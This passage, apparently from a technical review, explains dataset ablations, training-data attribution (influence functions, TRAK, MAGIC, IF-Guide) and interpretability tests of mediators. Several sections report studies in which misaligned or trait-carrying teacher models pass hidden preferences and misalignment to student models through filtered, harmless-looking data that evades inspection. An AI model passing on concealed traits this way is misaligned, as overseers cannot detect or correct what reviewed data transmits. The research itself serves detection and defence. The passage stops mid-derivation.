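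The researchers could hardly tell the two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air apart by talking to them. The version trained on the 164 conflicting examples retained its knowledge of the charter and was about as likely as the other to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. The researchers could see the effect of the fine-tuning data only in its decisions about ships.

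## What a difference in scores proves and what it leaves open

When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 training examples, their model's decisions about ships reversed. The new examples almost certainly caused the reversal, because the two versions otherwise had the same training and a gap of 77 points is hard to attribute to chance. Changing only the data in this way provides causal evidence without requiring anyone to look inside the model.

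A good dataset ablation supports the claim that replacing one dataset with another, in a given mixture and at a given token budget, changes the average score of models of a given design on a given test by a certain amount. People usually want to claim more, such as that a particular property of the data caused the change, that other models would show the same effect, that the score indicates how the model will behave with users, or that a dataset is harmless because the score didn't change. These broader claims all need further evidence.

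### One dataset, four differences

Suppose a developer wants to know whether informal writing makes an assistant rude. The developer trains some models with 5 billion tokens of cookery forum threads, and others with 5 billion tokens of encyclopedia articles about history instead. After the same post-training, the forum models reply rudely to 8% of test questions and the article models to 3%.

With enough runs, this shows that choosing the threads over the articles raised the rate by five points. It doesn't show that informal writing was responsible, because the threads also differ from the articles in topic, length (about 200 words instead of 2,000) and format (a question and replies instead of continuous prose).

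To separate these explanations, the developer can build control datasets, which change one property of the threads and keep the others as they were. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Property changed | Rude replies |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery threads | None | 8% |
| Similar threads from a history forum | Topic | 8% |
| Cookery threads in formal language | Style | 4% |
| Cookery threads joined into long documents | Length | 8% |
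| Cookery threads turned into continuous prose | Format | 7% |
| Cookery threads reworded in the same style | None, apart from the rewording | 8% |
| Encyclopedia articles | All four | 3% |

The reworded threads are included because a language model would probably have to write the formal and prose versions, and its rewriting could have its own effect.

In this example, formal language removes four of the five points, so style matters more than anything else about these threads. But informal language might make a model rude only when people are replying to one another. The developer can check by rewriting the encyclopedia articles informally. If the rate stays at 3%, style matters only in combination with something else about the threads.

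Testing every combination of the four properties takes $2^4 = 16$ datasets, or 48 runs with three seeds each. A well-chosen set of eight combinations can estimate the average effect of each property if interactions among three or more of them are negligible, but it can't fully separate the interactions between pairs from one another.

"Informal style" is also a bundle of slang, insults and short sentences. Control datasets can separate only the properties that somebody thought of varying.

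*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses this method to investigate the observation that training on code improves reasoning. The researchers damaged either the structure or the meaning of code examples in ten programming languages, then fine-tuned models from five families, running 3,331 experiments. Damaging the structure hurt performance more than damaging the meaning, particularly on mathematics and programming tests. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, so the exact syntax doesn't seem essential. Even corrupted code with misleading content remained competitive if it kept the surface regularities of code, which would be hard to predict from reading the examples for their meaning.

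### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data with no visible trace of it, in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They told Qwen2.5 7B in its system prompt that it loves cats. This model was the teacher.
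2. The teacher wrote lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out replies in the wrong format, and a language model flagged any numbers that it could connect with cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

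The student answered "cat" 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The 95% interval across six seeds is wide, from 49.0% to 86.4%, but far above the starting rate. Blank and colleagues then trained other models on numbers from the same kind of teacher:

| Student | "Cat" before training | "Cat" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, the teacher's own base model | 2.0% | 67.7% |
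| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The preference passed only to the student whose base model came from the same pretraining run as the teacher's. Small changes in the other rows are unsurprising because, as *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out, fine-tuning on any data can shift answers to such open questions.

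An outside critic, Merve Hickok, suspected that references to the trait had survived the filtering. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't identify which numbers were associated with a trait better than chance. The table is further evidence against leftover references, because a hint about cats that other models could understand should have affected some of them too.

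Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained a small Llama model to continue lists with uniformly random numbers, but excluded 27% of those numbers from the loss so that the model didn't learn to predict them. When they excluded the numbers they estimated would most discourage the answer "elephant", the model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Excluding a random 27% had almost no effect. The most effective numbers to exclude varied between models, even when the models were made by the same recipe with different seeds, so nobody could compile a general list of "elephant numbers" to filter out.

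Misalignment can spread in the same way. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to give harmful answers in one area, had them respond to harmless prompts, and removed any response that another model judged harmful. After training on the remaining responses, an aligned copy of Llama gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time on average, up from 6.7%. The rate was 25.6% when the training data consisted of the fine-tuned models' solutions to mathematics problems.

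Askin and colleagues also separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of the text. In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, and the text can come from another model. They used one teacher misaligned on medical tutoring and another misaligned on sports summaries, and trained students with each teacher on text from both. Students of the tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on its own text and 51.7% when trained on the summary teacher's text. For students of the summary teacher, the rates were 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with the tutoring teacher's. The choice of teacher therefore made much more difference than the choice of text.

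Researchers who use synthetic data should also control for which model wrote it. Blank and colleagues confirmed that a teacher model with a preference for tigers can pass it on just by paraphrasing ordinary training examples. In the forum experiment, the same model should therefore reword every version of the threads, preferably one that doesn't share a base model with the models being trained.

### Whether the effect will recur

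The cat experiment had opposite results on the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. The training method also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The LoRA rank sets the size of this addition.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning first grows and then shrinks as the LoRA rank increases, and disappears when fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences with full fine-tuning. When they replaced the usual optimiser with a simpler one, students learned to predict the numbers about equally well but didn't come to prefer cats. These results don't show that the same thing happens in pretraining, which updates every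 parameter.

Whether a trait transfers also depends on the trait and the fine-tuning task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight more kinds of task. But when the task was summarising, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

Even a shared base model may not always be necessary. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Unlike lists of numbers, ordinary prose can convey an attitude through its meaning, which any model can learn.

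Conditions also matter for ordinary datasets. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the value of a data change as

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

The effect of a data change $a$ is the resulting change in a measure $f$, given the current checkpoint $\theta_t$, the mixture $w$ and the remaining token budget $B_t$. Changing any of these conditions can change the effect. For example, Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which filtered web text worked better than unfiltered text at first, but worse once training had repeated the smaller filtered pool too often.

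An estimate of the effect of one kind of data change may not hold for another. Suppose a model scores $40 + 12(1 - e^{-3w})$ when a data source has weight $w$, and the source's current weight is 1. Raising the weight to 1.1 adds less than 0.2 points, which makes the source look nearly worthless, but removing the source lowers the score by 11.4 points.

To argue that an effect is general, researchers have to repeat the ablation in models and data mixtures that differ in ways that might change the effect. Their argument is more convincing if they predict the results beforehand.

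### From the test to real use

The forum developer counted rude replies to single test questions, but real users write long messages, argue and come back the next day. Matlin and colleagues note that a benchmark samples one side of an ability rather than defining it, and they recommend testing on task formats that weren't used to find the effect. For rudeness, these could include long conversations, disputes over a mistake, and tasks where the assistant writes to a third person. If the models still differ in all of these, the difference is more likely to appear in real use, though only a trial with real users would measure it there.

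Even simple behaviour can be hard to score. Nief and colleagues counted answers that contained the target animal's name. Students that should have learned to prefer wolves often answered "wolverine", and some that should have preferred dragonflies chose bees. This method counts these answers as failures, although the training probably influenced them.

### When the score doesn't move

Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment shows that a test can easily miss a large effect. They fine-tuned a student with Qwen's standard system prompt, which tells the model its name and maker. When they tested the student with that prompt, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers. When they tested the same trained model without the prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

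A low LoRA rank could also hide the effect. The eagle preference was strong at rank 64 but weak at rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues had used for open models.

A claim that a dataset has no effect needs more than a narrow confidence interval. The researcher should test the model in several contexts, including some that resemble the training data. It also helps to test a positive control, which is a similar model trained on a dataset known to cause the behaviour. If the test can't detect the behaviour in that model, its failure to detect an effect of the new dataset is only weak evidence that there is none.

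Opposite effects can also cancel out. If half of a forum's communities made models ruder and the other half made them politer by the same amount, removing the whole forum would not change how polite they are on average. Testing the halves separately would reveal both effects.

### Five questions about evidence

Matlin and colleagues sort claims about training data into five questions:

| Question | What answers it | What the answer leaves open |
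|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed to a behaviour? | Estimates of each document's contribution, for a stated behaviour and data change | Whether the same data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspecting the documents' content, wording and structure, and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that people see |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions checked against evidence not used to make them | Whether changing the data will have the predicted effect |
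| Does a particular data change help? | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | Whether the reason for the change was right, and whether it will work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of how the data affects the model's internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

A dataset ablation shows whether a data change helps. Developers don't have to work through the other questions first, but a successful change doesn't confirm the idea that led them to try it.

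Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with 2025 work by Coalson and colleagues, who estimated how much each training document contributed to toxic output from a small Pythia model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Some documents had high scores only because they shared common words with toxic text or contained a few unusual tokens.

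Coalson and colleagues then worked with single tokens, penalising about 2% of them during training, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. The intervention clearly worked on that corpus, but nobody has shown that the same criterion for choosing tokens would work on another one, or that it would beat a toxicity classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used to find the criterion is included.

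### Is a mechanism necessary?

Some researchers think that controlled ablations and selectors that need little computation, such as quality classifiers, are enough for choosing data. An ablation tests the decision itself, so if a filter improves the model without unacceptable side effects, the developer can use it even if everyone is wrong about why it works. FineWeb, for example, changed how it removed duplicates because of ablation scores that its builders had not expected. Explanations also use computation that could go to more ablations or more training.

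Matlin and colleagues think that explanations can justify the extra computation, because a developer can reuse an explained property of the data on new text. They propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would use attribution to find a useful property in one corpus, turn it into a filter, and apply the filter to a separate corpus. They would compare this with methods that need less computation, giving those methods the same total, including the computation used to find the property, and letting them use any left over for extra training. Matlin and colleagues haven't run this comparison. They also accept that developers can test a useful data change before anybody understands how it works.

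Others argue that nobody can predict where an effect will hold without knowing its mechanism. Ablations cover only the conditions tested, and developers care most about models that are too expensive to train twice. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues measured how an instruction to love an animal shifts Qwen's internal activity, then added the same shift to a copy without the instruction. Across 16 animals, the copy's response predicted how strongly a student would acquire the preference, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, the shift never produced the preference, and no student learned it.

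Peacocks seemed to be an exception, because the shift worked well but the student didn't learn the preference in two passes through the data. It did learn it after ten passes. A researcher who looked only at the student's score after two passes would have concluded that this preference couldn't be transferred.

However, researchers found the need for a shared base model by training different students and comparing their answers, without examining the models' internals. The mechanism also has limits, since Blank and colleagues found that it doesn't explain a similar effect in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A mechanism can suggest where an effect will recur, but researchers still have to test whether it does.

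How much it matters why one dataset scored higher depends on the decision. A company choosing between two corpora for its next model can test both near the intended scale and use the better one. If it wants a filter to reuse on future web text, it should know which property the filter selects and test it on fresh documents, but it doesn't need to know the mechanism. For a model far larger than any it can test, understanding the mechanism may be the only way to foresee that a trend in small models won't continue.

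The difference matters most when a company wants to declare a dataset safe, because that claim covers prompts and situations nobody has tested. Suppose the company wants to train a new assistant on text from an older one that may be misaligned, and both are built on the same base model. Every document looks harmless, and a trial run shows no change. The number experiments are a reason to distrust that result and to get the text from an unrelated model instead. That would prevent any transfer that depends on a shared base model, but the new assistant could still pick up attitudes from what the text says.

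## Tracing an effect to particular documents

A dataset ablation gives one number for the whole dataset, but individual documents can have very different effects. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on a dataset in which half the examples were ordinary code and half had security flaws. Another model rated the fine-tuned model at about 1 out of 100 for "evil", so the dataset looked almost harmless. When they trained only on the examples that seemed to contribute most to this trait, the score was about ten times higher.

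Documents in the same dataset can have opposite effects that cancel out in the total, so a developer building a filter needs to know which documents to remove. For example, deleting all of Reddit to reduce bias would also delete posts from any communities that counteract it. Training data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to a behaviour. Researchers either retrain many models on different subsets of the data or use gradients from one training run to estimate the results of retraining.

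### Learning from many retrained models

The most direct method is to leave out one document at a time and retrain. A corpus of a million documents would need a million extra runs. Each run would also have to be repeated with different random seeds, because removing one document usually changes a model far less than changing the seed does.

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use every run to learn about many documents at once. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the corpus, then fit a formula that predicts a model's score from the documents in its subset. The simplest version is a sum:

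$$\hat m(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

Here $\hat m(S)$ is the predicted score of a model trained on subset $S$, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $\tau_i$ is the contribution of document $i$. If a Reddit thread has a fitted contribution of 0.02 to a bias score, including that thread in the subset raises the predicted score by 0.02. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design in their memorisation experiment, but compared averages instead of fitting a formula.

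Estimating a separate effect for every document takes at least as many training runs as there are documents, unless the researcher assumes that most documents have no effect. For a large corpus, estimating one effect for each group of documents is more practical.

### The influence function

An influence function needs only one trained model. It estimates how that model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples:

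$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

At this minimum, the gradient of $L$ is zero. Now give example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the gradient of the new sum is zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$$

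For a tiny $\epsilon$, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The second term is approximately $\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

To get the effect on a behaviour $m$, such as the log-probability of an insulting reply, we multiply the shift by the gradient of $m$ and divide by $\epsilon$:

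$$I(z) = -\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{T} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

With this sign, a positive score means that giving $z$ more weight raises $m$. Removing $z$ takes away its weight of $1/N$, so the predicted change in $m$ is $-I(z)/N$. Other papers use different sign conventions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores how much a document lowers the loss on a question, so its formula has no minus sign.

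The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The gradient of the loss on an example $z$ shows which way that example pushes the parameters. Where the loss curves sharply, the parameters hardly move, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. In a flat direction they can move a long way. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this difference.

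The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 26 quadrillion entries for a model with 160 million parameters. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Other researchers have used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

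The derivation also assumes that training ended at a minimum and that the new minimum is close by. Language models rarely meet these conditions.

### Dropping one number from an average

Even when they hold, removing an example is a much bigger change than adjusting its weight slightly. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ on each data point $z$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 3$.

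The gradient of the loss on 6 is $3-6=-3$, and the Hessian is 1. The behaviour of interest is the estimate itself, so the gradient of $m$ is also 1. The influence of the 6 is therefore $-1\times1\times(-3)=3$, and the predicted effect of removing it is $-3/3=-1$. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimate actually falls by 1.5.

The prediction is too small because the formula keeps the Hessian at its old value. Removing the 6 leaves only two thirds of the weight, so the curvature falls to 2/3 and the estimate moves 1.5 times as far as the formula predicts.

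In this example, the prediction is too small by the same factor for all three numbers, so the ranking is still correct. If there were a million numbers, the error from removing one would be negligible. For a language model, the curvature of its loss changes as the parameters move, and the computed Hessian is only approximate. The errors can therefore differ between documents, so the ranking may be wrong too.

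### Checking the scores against retrained models

One common test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ and measure each result $m(S_j)$. For each subset, they also add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the documents in it. The test score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big(m(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M},\ \big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big)_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

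Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran this test on four methods in EleutherAI's open-source attribution software. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, attributed its loss on 50 test passages, and retrained it 400 times:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, differentiated exactly | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the run | 0.39 |
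| EK-FAC influence function | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Chance variation between the retrained models can't explain the three low scores, because MAGIC predicted the same models almost perfectly. But MAGIC needs saved states from throughout training. If a developer releases only a finished model, outsiders can use MAGIC to trace the effects of their own fine-tuning data, but not of the pretraining data.

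Another test is to remove the top-ranked data, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same amount at random. Quirke and colleagues took the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had learned little about biological threats, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about such threats. They used MAGIC to score how much each token contributed to the model's performance on questions about biological threats. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

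A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Removing the top-ranked data checks only the top of the list, while using random subsets also checks whether many small scores add up correctly.

To find out why attribution fails, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on made-up facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. The model could only have learned each fact from the documents that taught it, so the researchers knew which documents a good method should rank highest.

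When a model learned each fact from one document, a gradient method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When the model learned each fact from 50 documents, fewer than 10% of those documents were in TRAK's top 50. For the EK-FAC influence function, the corresponding figures were 70% and 45%. Leaving out one of 50 similar documents would probably change little, so each should get a low score, but they should all still rank above documents about other facts.

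*DATE-LM* (2025) reported that no attribution method was best at all three tasks of selecting data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. Simple alternatives that don't attempt attribution were sometimes good enough. The choice of method also affects which documents a researcher finds. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods agreed moderately on how to rank the training data when they used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreed little when they used different kinds.

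### Errors that build up during training

Trajectory-based methods such as SOURCE follow the training run instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. Suppose the training program uses example $z$ at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps. If the program had left $z$ out of that one update, the loss on a validation example $v$ would have changed by approximately

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(v,\theta_T)^{T}\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\Big]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

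The last factor is the change that $z$ made to the parameters at step $t$. The product in brackets shows how each later step, with learning rate $\eta_s$ and Hessian $H_s$, shrinks or enlarges that change ($I$ is the identity matrix). The first gradient converts the resulting parameter change into a change in loss. A positive value means that $z$ helped the model predict $v$.

In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identified three sources of error in this estimate. The biggest source that earlier methods had left uncorrected was a mismatch with the optimiser. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each parameter's update separately and carries over part of earlier updates. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with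 the results of retraining. The table shows the rank correlations:

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each training step's response to a change is linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. In small image classifiers, the method ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, but much less well early on. The third source of error, rounding and other hardware effects, was small.

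Pretraining usually uses a higher learning rate and far more steps, so the estimates are likely to be worse there. Deng and colleagues also removed each example from only one update, so their results don't show how well the method predicts the effect of entirely removing a document that the model sees several times.

The scores were also used to choose training data during a run. Scores from looking a few steps ahead often worked as well as scores from a complete earlier run, or better. In one image classifier, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001.

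### From toxic documents to toxic tokens

Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to stop models from learning to write toxic text. They trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. To represent toxic behaviour, they took a large set of toxic sentence endings from a benchmark and averaged the gradients of their log-probabilities. A high influence score meant that a training document made toxic endings more likely in general. They removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

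Removing up to a tenth of the documents had little effect. Removing half produced the 33% reduction, but also raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy by 13% on LAMBADA. Coalson and colleagues didn't compare this with removing a random half, so some of the damage may be due to having less text.

Common words and punctuation had inflated many of the scores. A single score for a long document can also hide one short insult, and deleting the document discards everything around it. The researchers therefore changed the method, which they call IF-Guide:

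1. They averaged the gradients for harmless endings too, and subtracted these from the toxic average. This reduces the effect of features that both kinds of text share.
2. They scored single tokens. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its influence score splits up in the same way.
3. They marked the top 1% of tokens and began with the documents in which these were most numerous and had the highest scores. They added the token on either side of each one and stopped at 2% of the corpus.
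4. They trained a new model with a penalty on the chosen tokens.

If $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $T$ is the set of chosen tokens, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on all the other tokens. The second sum falls when the model gives the chosen tokens less probability, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Coalson and colleagues set it to 1.

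They tested each model by generating 25 continuations of every prompt and rating them with an automatic toxicity classifier. For comparison, they also used the same classifier to filter toxic documents out of the training data, and replaced them with clean text:

| Model | Training | Average of the highest toxicity ratings (0 to 1) | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
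| Pythia 160M | Ordinary | 0.56 | 56% | 25.8 |
| Pythia 160M | Toxic documents filtered out | 0.34 | 30% | 25.6 |
| Pythia 160M | IF-Guide | 0.10 | 5% | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 0.58 | 59% | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Toxic documents filtered out | 0.37 | 35% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IF-Guide | 0.13 | 9% | 23.0 |

Across four models of up to about a billion parameters, the average highest rating fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, which a second classifier rated, the two measures fell by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.8. As a side effect, perplexity rose by 4% for the smallest model and by 29% for Llama. Coalson and colleagues think Llama's larger increase may be due to the small training set.

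The penalty accounts for much of the improvement. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 58% of prompts produced a toxic continuation after ordinary training, and 33% did after document filtering. Leaving the chosen tokens out of the loss without penalising them reduced the share to 26%, and penalising them reduced it to 9%. Choosing tokens did somewhat better than filtering documents even without the penalty, although the two methods also used different criteria for toxicity.

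Some settings mattered a great deal. When the penalty covered no neighbouring tokens, 43% of prompts produced a toxic continuation. Adding one neighbour on each side reduced this to 9%, but adding two raised it to 45%, perhaps because the penalty then covered too much harmless text. With a penalty much stronger than 1, training became unstable and the models tended to repeat tokens endlessly.

Tokens are a better unit when a few words in a long document cause the behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that averaging over a whole document obscured the few tokens that stated their made-up facts. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% probability therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would with the negative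 log-odds, even if it states the fact.

One simple gradient method found 1% of the correct documents. When Yu and colleagues used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, it found 30%. It found 35% when they changed the loss instead, and 100% when they did both.

On a separate benchmark of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents that TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 40% with the new loss, instead of 8%. Using only the top ten tokens made little further difference, so the best unit seems to depend on how concentrated the evidence is. A token's score also depends on the words before it, so it doesn't predict the effect of deleting that one word from the text.

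### Shared wording, the choice of query and groups

Attribution methods often give high scores to documents that only share words with the query, the example of behaviour the researcher wants to explain. In one of Kowal and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The influence function gave high scores to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Attributing an internal feature linked to the trait, instead of the answer's exact wording, gave more relevant results. Yu and colleagues saw the same fault in TRAK, whose success rate fell to almost zero when they added irrelevant documents in the format of their test questions.

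Using many queries makes the result depend less on the wording of any one. Coalson and colleagues found that 1,000 examples of toxic and harmless text were too few for IF-Guide, while 10,000 worked almost as well as the full set of about 84,000. They took their examples from a benchmark because toxic text from the model itself was too rare and too uniform to be useful. Matlin and colleagues recommend repeating an attribution with different queries, phrasings and checkpoints to see whether the result holds.

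Quirke and colleagues describe a method for behaviours without a fixed correct answer, such as giving harmful advice. A judge model rates how strongly each of many replies to the same prompt shows the behaviour, and these ratings are used to weight each reply's gradient. Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find the training data behind emergent misalignment. Removing that data reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

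As with whole datasets, the effects of single documents may not add up to the effect of a group. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, removing only the 1 raises the mean by 1.0, and removing only the 2 raises it by 0.5. These exact effects add up to 1.5, but removing both numbers leaves only the 6 and raises the mean by 3.0.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of documents. The model learns a skill only if its training data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group from the full set changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out scores are zero. The Shapley value gives each group a quarter of the credit. Adding up the credits predicts a score of one half for any two groups, but a model trained on groups 1 and 2 scores 0, and one trained on groups 1 and 3 scores 1. A datamodel with terms for combinations of groups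 can represent this dependence, but fitting those terms takes more training runs.

A filter removes many documents at once, so developers need to test the whole group it selects. If attribution suggests that a few Reddit communities cause most of the bias, a researcher can train some models without text from those communities and others without an equal amount of randomly chosen Reddit text. If only the first set of models is less biased, the text from those communities is worth removing.

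## Testing explanations inside the model

If retraining without a few Reddit communities makes a model less biased, the developer knows which text to remove, but not how that text increased the bias. The posts might have taught the model false claims about particular groups, or made it more likely to write like a hostile person. These explanations lead to different predictions about new data. If hostility is the cause, angry posts about football could also raise the bias score, and a filter for claims about ethnic groups would miss them.

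Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model and can help decide between such explanations. It identifies a candidate mediator, an internal feature or component through which a dataset may affect behaviour. Researchers can then change the candidate directly and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

### What can serve as a mediator

When a language model processes a token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for mediators in these numbers or in the parts of the model that compute them:

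- A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern of change in the activations. In a model with 5,120 activations per token at each layer, it is a list of 5,120 numbers that researchers can add or subtract.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise something from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and people can often describe what it responds to, as OpenAI explains in an account of its work on GPT-4o.
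- An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may never use. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Showing that a feature affects behaviour requires intervening on it.

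### From an internal change to a tested mediator

A full test has four steps:

1. **Find a change.** The researcher runs the models trained with and without the dataset on the same prompts and looks for internal differences. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe starting with the autoencoder features whose activations differ most between the two models.
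2. **Block it.** The researcher holds the feature at its level in the model trained without the dataset and checks whether the behaviour fades.
3. **Induce it.** The researcher adds the feature to the model that never saw the dataset and checks whether the behaviour appears.
4. **Predict.** The researcher uses the feature to forecast the effect of new datasets, then trains on them to see if the forecasts were right.

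Training changes many features at once, so the first step only identifies candidate features. Blocking a feature can mislead because it may stop harmful advice only by leaving the model unable to write sentences. Inducing shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but the dataset may have produced it in another way. The last step is the most useful to a developer choosing data, but few studies reach it.

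### What "22 of 30 points" assumes

In a hypothetical experiment, a model gives misaligned answers to 2% of questions before fine-tuning on a dataset and 32% afterwards. When the researcher blocks one feature in the fine-tuned model, the rate falls to 10%, which is still 8 points above the original rate. This 22-point drop doesn't necessarily mean that 22 of the 30 points added by the dataset pass through the feature.

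Let $Y(d,m)$ be the rate of misaligned answers from the model trained with the dataset ($d=1$) or without it ($d=0$) when the feature is at level $m$. Its natural levels in the two models are $M_1$ and $M_0$. Then

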